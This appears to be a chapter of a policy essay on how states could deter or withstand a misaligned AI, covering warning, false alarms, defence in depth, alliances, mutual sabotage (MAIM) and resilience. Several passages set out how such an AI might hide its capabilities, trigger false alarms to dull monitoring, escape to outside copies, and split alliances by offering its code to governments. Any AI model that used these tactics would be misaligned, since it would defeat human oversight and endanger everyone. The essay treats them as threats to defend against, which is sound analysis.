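Most invasions give some warning because armies have to call up reserves and move fuel and ammunition to the border, which their opponents can see. An AI preparing for war might rent servers, study chemistry or make friends with officials, as thousands of harmless users do every day, so people might not realise that a conflict had begun. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

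Better monitoring helps less than one might expect because real attacks are rare. Suppose a program monitors 10,000 AI systems, one of which is preparing an attack. If the program detects 99 percent of real preparations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless systems, it will raise about 100 false alarms, so each alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real.

Operators who see many false alarms learn to ignore them, and an attacker can cause false alarms to encourage this. In the spring of 1973, Israel called up some of its reserves when Egypt seemed ready to attack across the Suez Canal, but no attack came. Egypt kept holding exercises near the canal. When it massed its forces again in October, Israeli intelligence considered war unlikely until a few hours before the invasion. A misaligned AI could similarly cause many harmless incidents before a real attack. Staff can also misjudge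 an alarm without being misled in this way, as OpenAI's did in June 2026 with the alarm that came before the attack on Hugging Face.

An unreliable alarm is still useful if the response is cheap. Suppose an attack would do $1 billion of damage, and isolating the suspect system for a day would prevent it at a cost of $1 million. If there is a 1 percent chance that the alarm is real, isolating the system prevents $10 million of damage on average, ten times its cost. Shutting down every data centre in the country would probably cost more than it saved.

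Governments often parade their weapons because a visible arsenal deters attack, but a misaligned AI has good reason to hide its strength. People are therefore likely to underestimate the capability gap, and they may not discover that an AI is clearly superior until it no longer needs to hide it.

People could in principle surprise the AI too, for instance by preparing to isolate data centres without discussing the plan on any network. But plans that governments publish may end up in later models' training data. An AI roughly as capable as people would often leave traces that people could recognise. A clearly superior AI might still leave signs, but people would tend to find innocent explanations for them. An overwhelmingly superior AI might give no recognisable warning at all.

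### Defense in depth

When people can't count on a warning, they need defenses that hold long enough for them to notice the attack and respond. Soldiers call this defense in depth. Defenders make the attacker fight through a series of positions instead of trying to stop him at the border, so that he loses time and strength before they counterattack. Soviet forces stopped a large German offensive this way at Kursk in July 1943, though they had months to prepare because they knew it was coming.

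Extra layers of defense give limited protection if the same skill gets an AI through all of them, but even a layer that eventually fails can be useful if it gives defenders more time to notice the attacker. Suppose each of ten layers takes an intruder a day to get through, and defenders have a 20 percent chance of noticing it on any given day. They then have an 89 percent chance of noticing it before it gets through the last layer. If the intruder hides well enough to reduce the daily chance to 2 percent, the overall chance falls to 18 percent.

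Layered defenses give defenders less time against a fast attacker. An AI might get through ten software defenses in an hour, before anyone had read the first alert. The delays that still work are those that don't depend on how fast the attacker thinks. If a bank holds every large transfer for 24 hours, a superhuman AI has to wait too, unless it can persuade someone at the bank to make an exception.

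Mueller describes other ways to make targets harder to destroy, such as decoys, spare equipment kept in allied countries, and the ability to rebuild quickly. He also warns that "hardening" means very different things for different targets. A concrete wall may protect a data centre from a missile, but it does not protect the software from a hacker or the staff from bribery.

Defense in depth also needs a reserve of people who know what to do after the alarm and can do it without the network under attack. With one, it should work reasonably well against an AI near parity with the defenders. The physical delays it imposes would still be useful against a clearly superior AI. An overwhelmingly superior AI could probably avoid most layers by attacking in a way nobody had planned for.

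### Allies

States that fear a stronger power often unite against it even when they distrust each other, as Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. But an alliance works only if its members agree on who the enemy is and each expects to do better by staying than by leaving. A misaligned AI would threaten every government, so it might unite them if they met both conditions.

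A skilled opponent tries to fight its enemies one at a time. In 1805 Prussia stayed neutral while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia, and he crushed Prussia the following year. An AI could offer neutrality to a country that considered its neighbours a greater danger than the AI.

Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests a more active version. An AI could send copies of its code to foreign governments with little to lose, along with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. This would give the AI somewhere new to run and make other countries suspect each other of accepting the offer.

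The AI would need only one government to accept its offer. If it approached 190 governments and each had a 99 percent chance of refusing, independently of the rest, the chance that all refused would be only 15 percent. If only 20 had enough advanced chips to run it, the chance that all 20 refused would be 82 percent. Controlling where chips go could therefore do more to keep an alliance together than asking every country to join.

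Governments would have good reason to doubt the AI's promise, since it could abandon them once it was strong enough. But a government about to lose a war or facing a revolution might accept a very risky offer. An alliance could reduce the temptation by promising to help any member that reported such an offer.

Even without an offer, each member would want others to bear most of the cost. If every country but one shut down its data centres, the remaining country would gain an economic advantage, and the AI might still be able to run there.

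An alliance against the AI would be easiest to hold together when the two sides were near parity, because the AI would have the least to offer its members, but governments might not yet think they needed one. An alliance would matter most against a clearly superior AI, which people could defeat only by combining their resources. An overwhelmingly superior AI might manipulate the members or defeat them even if they fought together.

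### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The conditions for deterrence are easier to meet when both sides are human. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore proposes deterring states from building a superintelligence, rather than deterring the superintelligence itself. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

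MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack without being destroyed in return. But *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that MAIM works quite differently. Under MAIM, states threaten to act before a project succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack, which is more like American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon.

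Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to feel threatened by an AI project whether or not its owners can control what they build. The owners might use an AI they control to dominate everyone else, and one they can't control could harm people everywhere. Even an ally that didn't fear domination might want to stop the project because it feared a loss of control.

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives highest priority to deterring an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. A rival that detected one could respond in stages, perhaps starting with secret sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally a wider conflict. Each stage would give the other side a chance to stop.

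States probably have the means to disrupt such projects. Advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

### Objections to mutual sabotage

The most common objection is that the line a state must not cross is hard to draw. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI research becomes more automated gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, ask at what point in this process China would act against the United States. A state could keep taking small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack.

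Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. States could start with fairly vague limits and clarify them in talks. This reply is reasonable for deliberate, recognisable attacks, but it works less well for research that a government may consider legitimate.

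Timing makes the problem harder. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, warns that once AI systems can run their own research, rivals may have too little time to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. If those projections are wrong, states could agree on an earlier limit.

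States would also need to see what their rivals were doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than supporters of deterrence admit. States could demand inspections and threaten sabotage if a rival refused, but MIRI considers this circular because the threat depends on already being able to detect violations, which is what the inspections are for. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and add inspections and checks on the location of chips later.

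It is also unclear whether sabotage would stop a project or just slow it down. MIRI notes that engineers can restart training from a saved version, and that even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's author had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but this never stopped AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

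Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND find a problem with the threat of sabotage, even if sabotage works. A state that gives up its project ends up in much the same position as one whose project is destroyed by a rival, so it might as well continue and hope for the best.

Sabotage may have to be very likely to succeed before the threat of it deters a state. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the state, giving it up is worth 0, and having the project successfully sabotaged is worth −10. The state will continue unless sabotage is more than 91 percent likely to succeed. If a treaty gave the state benefits worth 40 for stopping, a 55 percent chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter it. As with the AI that gets 10 percent by complying, improving the alternative to fighting can deter as effectively as strengthening the threat.

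Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. The threat could push a determined state toward safer methods, or make it divert money from research to protection. The state's refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. These would be real gains, but they fall well short of ensuring that nobody builds a misaligned superintelligence.

Finally, the sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and so never carry out their threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the danger of war part of any race to superintelligence and not something MAIM creates. They argue that agreed stages and regular communication would make escalation less likely.

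### What mutual sabotage does about misalignment

MAIM does not require anyone to know what a future AI will value or whether it will believe a threat, which are the most difficult questions about deterring an AI. A rule against fully automated research would also apply to every such project, so states could act without first finding out whether a particular system was misaligned.

That advantage disappears once the AI has copies outside its developer's data centres, because sabotaging the project would no longer stop the AI. States would therefore have to act before they had clear evidence of danger.

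Some forms of sabotage could help a misaligned AI. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counts stealing a rival's model as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. That may be true if the model is a tool, but stealing a misaligned model puts a copy of it in a second country, where engineers know less about it than its makers did.

The proposal also discourages states from protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals feel they can no longer stop them. Data centres that outsiders can disable would be easier to shut down in an emergency, but weak computer security would also make it easier for an AI to escape. The safest arrangement would combine strong barriers around the model with a power supply that people could cut, and states would have to design it deliberately.

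MIRI would move the limit much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Chip factories and large data centres are easier to monitor than research, and stopping their growth would give states more room for error. Such a limit would also delay the benefits of AI, which makes it harder to agree on. Since deterrence gets weaker as the capability gap grows, an early limit is much more promising against a misaligned AI than one that states enforce at the last moment.

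### Riding out the transition

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an alternative that does not require states to threaten each other's AI projects. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should prepare to survive the arrival of advanced AI, whoever builds it first. In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" a first strike has enough weapons left to respond, so its owner doesn't have to fire at the first warning.

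Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new weapons that rivals might build with AI, rather than trying to win the AI race or slow it down. They expect that a country able to survive a setback will have less reason to panic, and that its leaders will keep more options open.

Other authors recommend similar priorities. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, counts a country's ability to withstand disruption as part of its competitive strength. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. A government could do much of this on its own, without first agreeing with its rivals on what research to forbid.

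Preparing to keep food, water and electricity available during an attack is only a partly suitable strategy against a misaligned AI. It would help people through an early attack by a system that was not far ahead of them. It would also reduce the pressure to strike first, since people who could survive a mistake could wait for better evidence. But surviving the first attack may not be enough if the AI keeps getting stronger, and the strategy does nothing to stop anyone from building such an AI.

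Resilience can also protect a misaligned AI. Spare data centres, backup generators and the ability to restore a damaged model quickly would keep an American AI project running after a Chinese attack, but they would make the model harder to shut down if it were the enemy. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would need an exception for this case, so that essential services could continue without AI but the AI could not keep running without people's consent.

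### The ideas at each capability gap

Nobody has tried these ideas against a superhuman AI, so the table's entries are rough judgements. They assume people have prepared reasonably well. An AI that hid its strength could make a situation in the last column look like one in the first.

| Idea | What it depends on | Near parity | Clear superiority | Overwhelming superiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by punishment | The AI has something to lose, believes the threat and can't disable the means of retaliation | Can work if people know where the AI runs | Weak, because the AI can spread and hide | Fails |
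| Deterrence by denial | The AI's chance of winning is too low to risk what it gets by complying | Works best here, but not against an AI about to be replaced | Works only with very good defenses and a generous alternative | Fails |
| Avoiding a first strike | Neither side gains much by moving first | Possible but fragile | Very fragile until the AI is secure | The AI has little to fear from waiting |
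| Warning | Preparations leave signs that people recognise | Often available | Easy to misread | Probably absent |
| Defense in depth | Layers delay the attacker and defenders can respond in time | Holds fairly well | Holds where delays are physical | Mostly fails |
| Alliances | Members agree on the threat and gain by staying | Workable, but may seem unnecessary | Most valuable, and a target for division | Offers little protection |
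| Mutual sabotage between states | States can detect and disable a project before its AI escapes | Can work while the AI is in known data centres | Works only if the AI has no copies elsewhere | Too late |
| Riding out an attack | Essential services survive and people can recover | Holds fairly well | Limits damage and gains time | Offers little protection |
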